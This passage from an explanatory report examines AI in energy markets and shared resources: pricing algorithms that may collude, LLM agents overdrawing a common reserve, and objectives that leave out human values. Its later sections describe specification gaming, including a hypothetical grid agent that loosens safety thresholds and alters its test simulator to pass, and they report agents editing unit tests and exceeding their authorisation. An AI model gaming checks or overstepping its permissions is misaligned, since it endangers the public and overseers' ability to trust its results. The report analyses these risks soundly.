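| Medium demand, large cost differences | Not consistent | Not consistent | Not consistent |

Prices were also above the competitive level in the third market. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute this to market power created by the congested lines, so a high price alone would have been misleading.

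The short-memory results are weaker than they appear in the table. The researchers had expected bids to fall, but bids generally didn't. The researchers counted the two low-demand markets as consistent with collusion because the programs stopped punishing a generator that undercut the others. If bids stay high when the programs can't punish, much of the high price must have another cause, and the researchers accept that market power also supports it in these two markets.

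The set-up also makes collusion easier to learn than it would be in practice. The grid comes from an earlier study, where it was designed to allow strong collusion. Demand and costs never change within a market. During training, the part of each program that evaluates its choices may use information from the whole market, including what real competitors would keep from each other.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

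A common objection is that bidding programs would take too long to learn to collude. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that simple programs often need hundreds of thousands of rounds. With an auction every five minutes, 100,000 rounds take 347 days and 500,000 take almost five years. New plants and batteries would change the market in the meantime. A supplier could train its program in a simulator instead, but would have to guess how rivals' programs behave.

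Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, add that a firm would lose money while its program experimented with bad prices. They repeated Calvano's experiment and forced one program to raise its price. The other responded by cutting its own price, although it could have won more customers by leaving it alone. The programs may have learned to return to their usual price after any disturbance, which would make the apparent punishment less meaningful.

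High prices for both sellers also depended on the programs having the same settings. When one program stopped experimenting first, the other exploited it and earned more. Real competitors are unlikely to choose identical settings independently, but customers of the same software supplier might well have them.

Grondin and colleagues then built a program that overcomes some of these problems. It learns from past market data as well as new rounds, and it adapted quickly when its rival changed strategy. But to get high prices for both sellers, they gave the rival's market share a weight in the program's objective. That weight is close to the λ in the battery study, so the result doesn't show a program discovering collusion while pursuing only its own profit.

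More advanced programs don't necessarily collude more. Deng and colleagues compared simple reinforcement learning with two newer methods that use neural networks, and the newer methods generally settled closer to the competitive price. The risk of high prices fell further when different kinds of program competed. But the simulated generators also used neural networks, and two of their markets passed all three tests. The outcome seems to depend on both the algorithm and the market, so we can't tell from a simulation of shops whether programs would collude in electricity markets.

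Evidence from real markets where rivals don't share a supplier is also hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software raised average margins by 9 per cent. Grondin and colleagues object that such studies can't separate collusion from better pricing by each firm on its own.

### What regulators can do without an agreement

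Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing on prices but doesn't require each of them to charge as little as possible. If separate programs learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Deng and colleagues point out that the programs don't communicate or share an understanding as the law expects conspirators to.

When owners share a software supplier, the authorities have more to investigate, because every owner has a contract with it. Grondin and colleagues cite a 2024 brief from the US Federal Trade Commission, which argued that existing rules cover competitors who use the same pretrained pricing algorithm or agree on its settings. The agency would still have to persuade a court of this. An owner could also argue that it bought the software to maximise its own profit and did not know that the program was protecting its rivals.

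Regulators can act on market structure without proving intent. They could start by requiring operators to register the bidding software each battery uses, which Eschenbaum had to work out by hand. They could then measure concentration among software suppliers as well as battery owners. A common measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. For battery software it is 4,620 in New South Wales and 2,010 in South Australia. In Queensland and Victoria, the index for suppliers is more than twice that for owners, so checking ownership alone makes these markets look far more competitive than they may be.

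A supplier's share of 30 per cent of the capacity near the market price could trigger a closer look. Making this threshold a legal limit would be premature, because it comes from a single study and the capacity near the market price changes from one auction to the next.

Regulators could also test the software directly by giving it the same market data twice, once with battery B listed as a customer of the software supplier and once as a non-customer. If A's offers change, the program is treating B's profits or private data as relevant to A's bid. A program that has learned to hold back whenever prices are high might pass this test, so regulators would also need to check actual bids, as Eschenbaum did. The written reasons that Australian owners must give for revising a bid are less useful, because a reason such as "the price forecast has changed" may be true without revealing that the software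 also gave weight to a rival's profit.

The regulator could also cap a battery's offers near its estimated cost when the battery can move prices. In the invented example, a cap of $260 would make A offer its spare 50 MWh at or below that price. The operator would accept the offer, and the market price would fall to $280, whether A had held back because of market power, tacit collusion or shared software. But the regulator has to estimate what the energy would be worth if sold later. If it sets the cap at $200 when that value is $240, the battery may sell too early and have nothing left for a worse shortage that evening. Because the value changes with the battery's charge, a fixed cap would often be wrong.

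More capacity on congested lines would expose generators to more competitors. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations, prices were much closer to the competitive level when the lines had no capacity limits. Adding capacity also reduces ordinary market power, so a regulator wouldn't first have to establish whether the programs were colluding. But new lines are expensive and take years to build.

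Suppliers could also use learning methods that are less prone to collusion. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) claims in its title that collusion is impossible for agents that avoid any action that does worse than some alternative no matter what their rivals do. Even if that holds for battery auctions, it would not prevent collusion by a program whose supplier has set it to count a rival's profit as its own.

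## Several AI agents drawing on one shared stock

When several AI programs draw on one stock, such as a fishery or a shared energy reserve, they may together take too much. This commons problem is especially serious when the stock regrows, because overuse now also reduces how much there will be later.

### How a stock regrows and collapses

The standard model comes from fisheries science. If S is the current stock and K is the most that the environment can hold, the stock grows in each period by

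rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A small fish population adds little because few fish are breeding, and a crowded one adds little because food runs short. As the stock rises, regrowth changes at the rate r(1 − 2S/K), which is zero at S = K/2. Regrowth is greatest at that point and equals rK/4, the largest catch that can continue indefinitely.

Suppose K is 1,000 and r is 0.4, so regrowth peaks at 100 units per round when the stock is 500. Four users can then take 25 units each per round indefinitely. If they take 30 each, the stock falls to 480 and then to 460. Each fall reduces regrowth, so the decline speeds up. The stock loses 20 units in the first round, 39 in the tenth and 73 in the thirteenth, and runs out in the fourteenth. By then the four have taken 1,648 units, compared with 1,400 for a group that took 25 each. By the seventeenth round, the group taking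 25 each has the larger total, and its stock is still 500 units.

Taking exactly 25 each leaves no room for bad luck. If disease cuts the stock to 480, regrowth no longer covers the catch and the decline begins anyway. At 24 each, the stock would rise to 600 and recover from any shock that left it above 400.

Each user still has a reason to take more. A user who takes 30 units while the others take 25 keeps all 5 extra units, but all four users share the later loss.

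The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this argument famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), with the example of herders sharing a pasture. His account fits open access, where anyone may use the resource and nobody regulates it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered evidence that communities often manage shared resources well. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described how they monitor one another and impose penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. Her cases show that ruin isn't inevitable, but they don't show what share of communities avoid it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, 2017) notes the same gap between theory, which predicts that self-interested users will generally fail, and human societies, which sometimes find stable solutions.

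### Four copies of a model and one energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would preserve a shared reserve without any such rules. Each group consisted of four copies of the same large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Each agent managed the electricity of one simulated household. The researchers told it to protect its own supply and gave it no way to communicate with the others.

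Each household has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night, 3 of which it can do without. If the four households store their whole surplus in their own batteries, they still need 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh in total, from the reserve every night. The reserve holds 60 kWh, starts half full, and refills according to the regrowth formula. Households have to buy from the grid, at a higher cost, whatever the reserve can't supply. Heavy use also gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

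The researchers varied only the growth rate, which set peak regrowth at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh. They ran each setting ten times with each of three model families. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the researchers didn't tell the agents when it would end. The table shows how far the reserve was, on average, below half full, the level at which it regrows fastest.

| Demand as a share of peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
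|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 110% | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 120% | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three families preserved the reserve when demand was at or below peak regrowth and overdrew it when demand was higher. In the scarcest setting, the agents nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. Because of their earlier choices, they made at least 93 per cent of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

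They could have avoided this if each household had given up only about half a kilowatt-hour of its 3 kWh of flexible demand, because demand in that setting exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh a night.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested users would do under the same rules if each valued next round's service at γ times this round's. At γ = 0.95, a loss ten rounds away counts 60 per cent as much as the same loss now, and the users preserve the reserve in every setting. At γ = 0.90, it counts 35 per cent as much, and they overdraw the reserve in both scarce settings, by 36 and 58 per cent on the table's measure. The models' results were much closer to those of the less patient users.

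The calculation behind this comparison considers only plans that stay the same in every round. It accepts a plan as stable if its search finds no way for one user to gain more than about 5 per cent by departing from it, so it could miss a small incentive to overdraw. The researchers say the pattern could come from poor planning or mistakes about how the reserve refills, so it doesn't show that the models give less weight to the future.

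### How much this says about real energy systems

The agents seem quite likely to have misunderstood how the reserve refills, given what the researchers told them. The researchers explained that more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full, but not that the inflow shrinks again as the reserve empties. An agent could reasonably have thought that a lower reserve would refill faster. The agents saw the current level and the expected inflow, but no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't see that either was falling. The researchers did warn them that heavy use would lower future capacity for everyone, including themselves.

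At least two of the three models were small, cheap versions, and the main runs used low reasoning effort. With high effort, Gemini's shortfall in the scarcest setting fell from 46 to 10 per cent, but the other two didn't improve. A stronger model given past levels might do much better, but nobody has yet tried this in the same experiment.

Real batteries also don't refill the way fish stocks do. Solar panels can recharge an empty battery as well as a half-full one, so a night of overuse wouldn't start the same continuing decline. A real energy community would probably also have a contract, a meter in each home and an operator who can limit what each member draws.

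The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would drain a real battery. But it shows that requests can look reasonable individually and still add up to a bad outcome. Each agent asked for electricity that its household needed that night, and a tester who checked the answers one at a time could easily have found nothing wrong. To find such problems, developers have to run groups of agents together for many rounds.

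### Fishing villages and large groups

In an earlier experiment, agents could talk to one another and still usually failed to preserve a shared resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave double each month, up to that limit, so each agent can safely take 10 tonnes from a full lake. After every catch, the agents learn what each of them took and discuss it. They also played two equivalent games, about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, but its groups kept the resource going for the full 12 months in only 53 per cent of runs. Most of the models never managed it.

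All of those models are now old. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a similar fishing game with eight newer models, though not the strongest of 2026. The five agents in each group needed 7 units each per round to survive, or 35 in total, and the lake could supply 50. Only 52.5 per cent of groups that could talk but not make rules lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. The games differ too much to show how far models have improved, but the newer ones still often failed.

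Larger groups of agents may do worse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three small models write strategies in words and then turn them into computer code, so running groups of up to 256 agents took little compute. The researchers told the models to make half of the strategies serve the group and the other half serve the agent's own interest. In the shared-stock game, agents chose between restrained and intensive extraction for 20 rounds.

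The researchers then simulated a population of users who tend to copy the model and instruction of whoever is doing better. They scored the outcome from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best. The population settled at 91 per cent with groups of 4 and at 15 per cent with groups of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that a group of 4 sometimes consists entirely of restrained agents by chance, and does so well that others copy it. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of restrained agents, so the selfish agents usually do better.

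Instructing agents to serve the group wasn't always enough. When all 64 agents had this instruction, Gemini's strategies still reached only about half of the possible total. These agents couldn't talk, identify one another or punish anyone, and real users may copy each other less readily. The researchers cite one real case, in which AI companies' web crawlers, competing to download training data, overloaded some small code-hosting sites and took them offline. A server recovers once the traffic stops, so the damage is easier to undo than in a fishery.

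### Talking, foresight and contracts

Communication helped in GovSim. In a test with four of the better models, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent when they couldn't talk. In most conversations, agents agreed on a limit at or below the safe catch. Such agreements are fragile. When a greedy newcomer joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Communication also carries a risk in markets, because rival sellers could use it to agree on prices.

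Piatti and colleagues also had the agents consider a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the safe limit, which many of the models had trouble working out, so the gain may have come from the number and not from the moral reasoning. Giving agents only the limit would separate the two effects.

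Agents could also bind themselves in advance. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to get LLMs to cooperate in four short games. The most effective were contracts under which players pay each other depending on what they do, and mediators who choose for players who hand over their decision. Repeated play with the same partner also helped, but much of the benefit disappeared when partners kept changing. None of the games has a stock that shrinks or regrows. In the fishing example, a contract could require anyone who takes 5 extra units to pay the other users 6, which would remove the gain from overfishing.

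A designer can instead change each agent's reward. *Sustainability is possible despite greed* describes simulated agents whose reward gave equal weight to their own profit and the level of the stock. They learned to harvest sustainably and still make a profit, until the group grew too large for the resource to support. This works only if every owner accepts the same objective, and an owner who secretly drops the stock level from their agent's reward will earn more as long as the others keep it.

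### Monitoring, penalties and votes

Penalties deter overuse when the expected penalty is larger than the gain from overuse. If an inspector catches half of all violations, a user who would gain 5 units by overfishing needs to face a penalty of more than 10. Somebody also has to pay for the inspections and impose the penalties. If that job falls to the users, each would prefer to leave it to the others, because all of them benefit from enforcement but only the one who enforces bears the cost.

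Some AI agents appear to behave this way. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models built for step-by-step reasoning more often declined to pay to punish others, and also contributed less. Both the group and the individual agents ended up worse off. An energy operator could avoid the problem by having meters record every draw and charging violators automatically, so no user has to pay to punish another.

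Rehm let the agents write their own laws. They proposed each law as a short computer program, tested it in a copy of the game and voted on it. When fish were plentiful, groups that could pass laws survived intact in 75 per cent of runs, compared with 52.5 per cent for groups that could not, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a harsher version, the lake eventually supplied enough for only four of the five agents, and 2.5 per cent of the groups with laws survived without any agent starving.

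Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely voted for it. In a separate test, the same removal law passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the agent to be removed, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program didn't eliminate the difference. People who let agents write their own rules for a shared resource would therefore be wise to check, before each rule takes effect, whom it could cut off.

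Groups did better with a common fund. When the harsh game began with 100 spare units that the agents could share out by law, 11 of 40 groups survived without starvation, and 10 of those kept all five members.

### Allocation rules learned for people

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), in which AI allocated a shared resource among groups of four people playing for real money. A manager divides a pool of up to 200 units among the players, who each decide how much to return and keep the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent. To keep the pool full, players have to return about 71 per cent of what they receive, so a player who receives 50 units would return 36 and keep 14.

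Simple rules did badly. When the manager gave everyone equal shares, players could keep everything they received and still get a share in the next round, and only 5 per cent of games reached the fortieth round with all four players still receiving units. When shares were proportional to what each player had returned in the previous round, anyone who returned nothing got nothing, and so had nothing to return the next time. Under that rule, no game ended with all four players still receiving units, though 60 per cent ended with at least one.

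The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate human players and used reinforcement learning (RL) to find a rule that maximised the total these simulated players kept. With new human players, the RL rule produced a total about 150 per cent higher than the proportional rule, and the money was more evenly divided. It typically cut players off for one to five rounds if they returned too little, then brought them back with a generous offer. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was large.

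From this behaviour the researchers built a simpler rule:

share = w × (equal share) + (1 − w) × (share proportional to past returns), with w = (pool/200)²².

When the pool is full, w is 1 and every player gets the same amount. w falls to 0.32 at 190 units and to 0.10 at 180. A player who returned nothing last time would get 50 units from a full pool but only about 4 from a pool of 180.

Players did about as well under this formula as under the first RL manager. A retrained RL manager later produced a somewhat higher total, but with more inequality. Players preferred the formula and called it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers explained how the formula worked but told players only what the RL manager was designed to achieve. Even so, an operator that has to justify its decisions could use RL to discover a good rule and then use a readable version of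 it.

In a related experiment, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner to recommend which members of a group should be connected (*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). By the end, cooperation was 78 per cent in groups with the planner and 43 per cent in groups with fixed connections. The game had no shared stock, but this planner was also conciliatory towards people who didn't cooperate.

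The manager capped how much each of Koster's players could take from the pool, so the result applies to a reserve whose operator can enforce limits, not to an ocean fishery open to anyone with a boat. All the players were in Britain or the United States, and AI agents might respond differently from people.

An authority can also tie shares to the stock without AI. In the fishing example, it could give each of the four users 5 per cent of the current stock instead of a fixed 25 units. Both rules allow the same catch when the stock is 500. If a bad season cuts the stock to 400, the users take 80 units while 96 regrow, so the stock recovers. With a fixed 25 units each, they would take 100 and the stock would keep falling. The authority still has to measure the stock, which is much easier for a battery than for fish.

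## When the objective leaves out what people value

Designers often leave things out of an objective because they can't measure them. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) describes a heating and cooling controller whose reward is based on energy use and how far each room's temperature is outside the range of 20 to 26 °C. Humidity and air movement also affect comfort, but the test set-up had no sensors for them, so the researchers left both out. A room at 25 °C would get a perfect comfort score even if it were unpleasantly humid.

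An objective can also give a value the wrong weight. Or it can let the program raise its score without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The table shows how each failure might look in an invented office.

| Failure | What happens in the office | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The objective ignores humidity, so the rooms are cool but damp | Measure humidity and add it |
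| Wrong weight | Discomfort counts so little that the best score comes from letting the rooms reach 29 °C | Raise the weight |
| Specification gaming | The controller blows cold air at the temperature sensor while the desks stay hot | Move the sensor or block the trick |

Leaving a value out of the objective is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero. But an omission can be harder to correct than a badly chosen weight that the designer can see and adjust, because a designer who has forgotten a value may not know that anything is missing.

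### Values missing from the objective

The reward in *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of building controllers inside a model of a city's climate, covers only energy use and indoor temperature. It leaves out the heat that air conditioners release into the street. *WOFOSTGym* (2025) presents a crop simulator for training RL programs. Its default reward depends on yield, so researchers who care about fertiliser costs, water limits or runoff have to add a penalty for each.

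RAND warns about an omission that would hurt people more. In its hypothetical example, an AI system might divert electricity away from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance, because nothing in the system's objective would discourage it. *The Promise and Peril of AI in the Power Grid*, an article by three RAND researchers in The National Interest, describes another hypothetical case, in which a system built for efficiency cuts power to some homes on a congested network and exposes vulnerable people to outages.

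For example, suppose a power line can deliver 400 kW, but it serves 100 new homes that need 2 kW each and 100 old homes that need 4 kW each, so it is 200 kW short. A program that maximises the number of homes with power will supply all the new homes and 50 of the old ones, and the other 50 old homes will get nothing. If the operator instead rotated the cuts so that every home had power two-thirds of the time, an average of 133 homes would have power at any moment, rather than 150, but nobody would go without heat all night.

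The program needs no data on the homes' age or their residents' income. It cuts off old homes because each one uses as much electricity as two new ones. Human operators also have to choose whom to cut off in a shortage, so a fair test would compare the program with the rules they use now.

Giving old homes extra weight doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the program counts an old home as w homes, its plan stays the same until w exceeds 2, when it switches to supplying all 100 old homes and cutting off all 100 new ones. The designer could avoid both extremes by making each additional hour without power count more than the last, so that the best plan shares the cuts.

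### Comfort at the wrong weight

Liebeskind and colleagues measured how much the weight on comfort matters in a simulated house. They tried twelve weights between 0.02 and 2, using model predictive control (MPC) and two RL methods, SAC and DDPG, and averaged the results over three 14-day periods outside summer. At the lowest weights, leaving the heating off scored best. Discomfort then reached 2,390 kelvin-hours, equivalent to an average of about 7 degrees outside the comfort band over the 14 days.

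They also trained or configured each method with comfort as a hard limit. The table gives electricity use for the whole house, which has a floor area of 192 square metres.

| Method | Soft version, w = 2 | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 415 kWh, 6.5 kelvin-hours | 442 kWh, 4.3 kelvin-hours |
| RL (SAC) | 405 kWh, 13.1 kelvin-hours | 540 kWh, 7.5 kelvin-hours |
| RL (DDPG) | 409 kWh, 14.3 kelvin-hours | 530 kWh, 12.7 kelvin-hours |

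Switching from the soft version at the largest weight to the hard version raised electricity use by 7 per cent with MPC and by 30 to 33 per cent with RL. At that weight, the choice of algorithm changed it by at most 2 per cent. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does.

That conclusion is sound for the soft version, where suitable weights gave all three methods similar results. But at w = 2 the RL controllers left about twice as much discomfort as MPC. In the hard version, they used 20 to 22 per cent more electricity than MPC and still left the house less comfortable, so the algorithm mattered a good deal. MPC had more information about the house. The study covers one simulated house with perfect forecasts, and real forecast errors might affect the two formulations differently.

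The weight on comfort sets how much energy the controller will use to avoid discomfort. Between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort (one hour at one degree too cold) takes this house 0.08 to 0.6 kWh. Going from a weight of 2 to the hard limit takes about 13 kWh per kelvin-hour with model predictive control and up to 75 kWh with reinforcement learning. At $0.15 per kWh, even 13 kWh costs about $2. Many households would think that too much to avoid one kelvin-hour, so a strict limit can also give comfort the wrong weight.

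Researchers have no standard way of choosing these weights. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Togashi, which found 68 reward structures in 79 studies, with weights that the researchers had chosen by trial. Published weights are also hard to interpret. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) uses default weights of 0.2 for comfort, 0.4 for energy and 0.4 for carbon emissions. Emissions usually fall with energy use, so saving energy usually improves both terms, which together carry 80 per cent of the weight. The comfort term is also zero whenever the building is recorded as unoccupied, so it excludes the comfort of a night cleaner whom the occupancy data miss.

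An objective can include a harm and still give it too little weight, so checking that the harm is included isn't enough. In *CropGym* (2021), another simulated farm, the reward is the extra grain from fertilising minus a penalty for the weight of fertiliser. Suppose n kilograms of nitrogen per hectare produce 40n − 0.1n² kilograms of extra grain. If grain sells for $0.20 a kilogram and nitrogen costs $1 a kilogram, each kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kilograms of grain. With a penalty of 5 per kilogram, the reward is highest at 175 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. If nitrogen that washes into rivers does another $3 of damage for each kilogram applied, the penalty should be 20, and the reward is then highest at 100 kilograms.

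Even a small weight can do great damage if it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple example in which a program can repeatedly collect a small reward instead of a rare large one. The same problem could arise at a reservoir where releasing the water in a dry spell is worth 100 points but refilling takes 50 days, so the benefit averages 2 points a day. If the designer adds a bonus of 5 points for each day the reservoir is full, to encourage storage, the plan with the highest score is never to release the water.

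### Scoring well without doing the job

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately sets up a case of gaming. The researchers trained a program to clean a small simulated world, using a reward that only approximated good cleaning, and the program found two separate ways to exploit the difference on its own. Penalising those exploits eliminated the gaming in the trained program and restored much of the real performance, but the researchers had to know which exploits to penalise.

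*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a more serious, hypothetical example. An AI agent maintains the software that runs a utility's grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. It scores well on both measures, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

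Research on buildings, crops and grids appears to contain no documented case of an AI system gaming its objective while running real equipment. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, since few of them operate in the field and a company that caught one doing this would have little reason to publicise it. The closest cases are Ding's irrigation formula and the Maine paper mill. Ding's formula gave a better score for leaving a tree slightly too dry, but nobody showed that the controller exploited this. The mill inflated its baseline without using AI. The best field evidence is mild and concerns the weights an objective gives to different goals. The RL controller in Indiana saved electricity partly by keeping the house cooler.

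### How stronger optimisation can make the conflict worse

More capable systems might do much more harm with the same faulty objective. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The objective omits something that people value.
2. That thing competes for the same resource as something in the objective.
3. The system can reach states in which the loss is large.
4. Nobody corrects it in time.

In a hypothetical example, a program manages an aquifer and counts only farm income. Lowering the water table by d metres earns the farms 12d − 0.1d² and costs everyone else 0.5d² through dry wells and sinking ground.

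| Fall in the water table | Farm income | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 110 | 50 | +60 |
| 20 m | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 40 m | 320 | 800 | −480 |
| 60 m | 360 | 1,800 | −1,440 |

More optimising power helps up to a point and then makes things worse. If the pumps can reach only 10 metres down, the program does as much good as possible, even though its objective ignores the harm. But it will use the full depth of pumps that reach 60 metres, because farm income keeps rising until then.

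Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, and their utility U rises with each one. A constraint, C ≤ 0, describes what is physically possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. The program's objective is a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The program changes the world step by step and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

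If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the program could still take from it to raise the proxy. This isn't always disastrous. Leaving the wetland out of the river authority's objective did little harm, because the wetland's water supply couldn't fall below zero.

The main theorem gives a condition under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person with utility of u or less, however low u is, provided that the lower bound on some omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is that, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The converse also holds, so if the set isn't compact for some u, the guarantee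 fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

The sets are compact, for example, under a form of diminishing returns in which each attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it takes. This reasonably describes many resources. It is harder to meet the assumptions that the program's objective never changes, that nobody switches it off, and that it never stops optimising. The theorem also gives no time limit, so the harm could arrive in a week or a century.

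Marklund and colleagues instead ask how much information a safe objective has to contain. They prove a lower bound of

(1/p) × D bits,

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between an acceptable result and what an agent would achieve with an objective unrelated to what people want. They conclude that the information required is impractically large, and that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes will therefore tend to cause a catastrophe.

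The bound depends heavily on the inputs. If p is one in a million, an acceptable result scores 0.5, and an unrelated objective would achieve about 0.001, then the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That much information is easy to supply, though meeting the bound doesn't guarantee safety. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that an objective may have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

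The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes, but knowing how good one group is still reveals nothing about the others. This assumption seems too pessimistic for a reservoir, because a level of 51 per cent is nearly as good as one of 50 per cent. It is more plausible for an agent that writes software, where a small change to the code can have very different effects.

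They accept that most known cases of gaming are benign and that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they find it. They also prove that limiting an agent's optimisation by the right amount can make an imperfect objective useful, as the 10-metre pumps do in the aquifer example.

### A cooling controller and a water agent

Whether the four premises hold depends on the system. The program in the Trane trials chose settings for a cooling plant within fixed limits. At the other extreme would be an agent that set reservoir releases for a whole region, approved pumping, traded water rights and could order new pumps. No authority is known to have given one program all these powers.

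Both objectives would leave something out. An objective based on electricity alone doesn't count the water that cooling towers evaporate. The designers of the water agent might overlook sinking land, fish or unregistered wells. They may still need to list these things even if they use a modern language model, which already knows people care about fish. Marklund and colleagues say their results also apply to objectives learned from human judgements. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) raises a more practical concern, that even a language model that normally protects living things may make destructive choices when someone gives it a quota or tells it to treat one metric as its sole objective.

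It is less certain that the omitted value competes for the same resource. The Trane program kept to its limits about as well as the old rules had, so much of its saving probably didn't make the occupants less comfortable. An agent managing water could find similar savings, for instance by watering crops when less will evaporate. Once these run out, any further saving has to come from warmer rooms or a drier river. A dry region may reach that point early, while in a wet year there may be enough water for everyone.

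The two systems differ most in how bad the outcome can get. The cooling program can make rooms too warm, but its fixed limits and the plant's own control system prevent anything much worse. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) finds that learning agents rarely replace the older controls entirely. In one design, a simpler controller outside the agent adjusts the agent's actions to keep them within the limits.

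Engineers might still forget to set a limit, such as one on humidity. But capping what the equipment can do also limits harms that nobody listed. For example, capping a fan's speed restricts how quickly it can dry or dampen a room, though mould could still grow over time.

The water agent could empty a reservoir, or drain an aquifer until the ground sinks permanently. Canals and pumps have maximum capacities, but the agent can order new pumps, just as the imaginary grid agent could rewrite its own safety thresholds. It therefore doesn't face the same kind of fixed limit as the cooling program.

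People can also correct a cooling controller quickly. They notice a hot room within hours, and the room recovers once operators switch the AI off. Slow damage, such as wear on the chillers, is harder to spot. An aquifer's water level may fall for years before wells run dry, and farmers who profit from pumping will resist a change. Hydrologists would probably notice the decline sooner, but that isn't always enough to stop it. The aquifer along the Snake River has been shrinking since the 1970s under human management.

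The argument fails for the cooling controller, because the losses it causes are limited and mostly reversible. It is much stronger for the water agent, mainly because of the powers people would have to give it.

### What the behaviour of frontier agents adds

Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 report that some of the most capable AI agents modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. AI companies also disclosed in 2026 that some of their most advanced agents had acted beyond what they were authorised to do.

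This evidence hardly applies to the Trane program, which could not edit its limits or the energy meter. A stronger optimiser with the same restrictions might still exploit an error in its model of the plant or a badly placed sensor.

An agent with access to a utility's software is much more like the coding agents, because it may be able to alter files, tests or permissions. We still can't infer how often it would cause harm. Test designers often look for failures deliberately, so their results don't show how often failures happen in ordinary work. Coding agents also get quick, automatic scores, which make it easy to learn tricks that pass a test. The effects of a water decision may take a season to appear, so an agent would have fewer chances to learn such tricks from real operation, although it could learn them in a simulator. The incidents are a good reason to prevent agents from altering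 limits and meters, but they don't show that AI systems are already mismanaging water or electricity.

### Partial remedies

A hard limit can protect something that people aren't willing to trade. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that optimising systems tend to treat values that should be absolute limits as weights that can be traded against other goals. In a mild example from the comfort study, all three "hard" controllers broke the comfort limits, partly because a test could start with the house already outside them. In practice, each method used a very large weight, and the RL versions limited only the average discomfort expected in training.

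A separate controller that overrides unsafe actions is more dependable, as long as the agent can't change it. But according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, the override alone gives an RL agent too little feedback during training, so engineers have also added penalties for breaking the limits.

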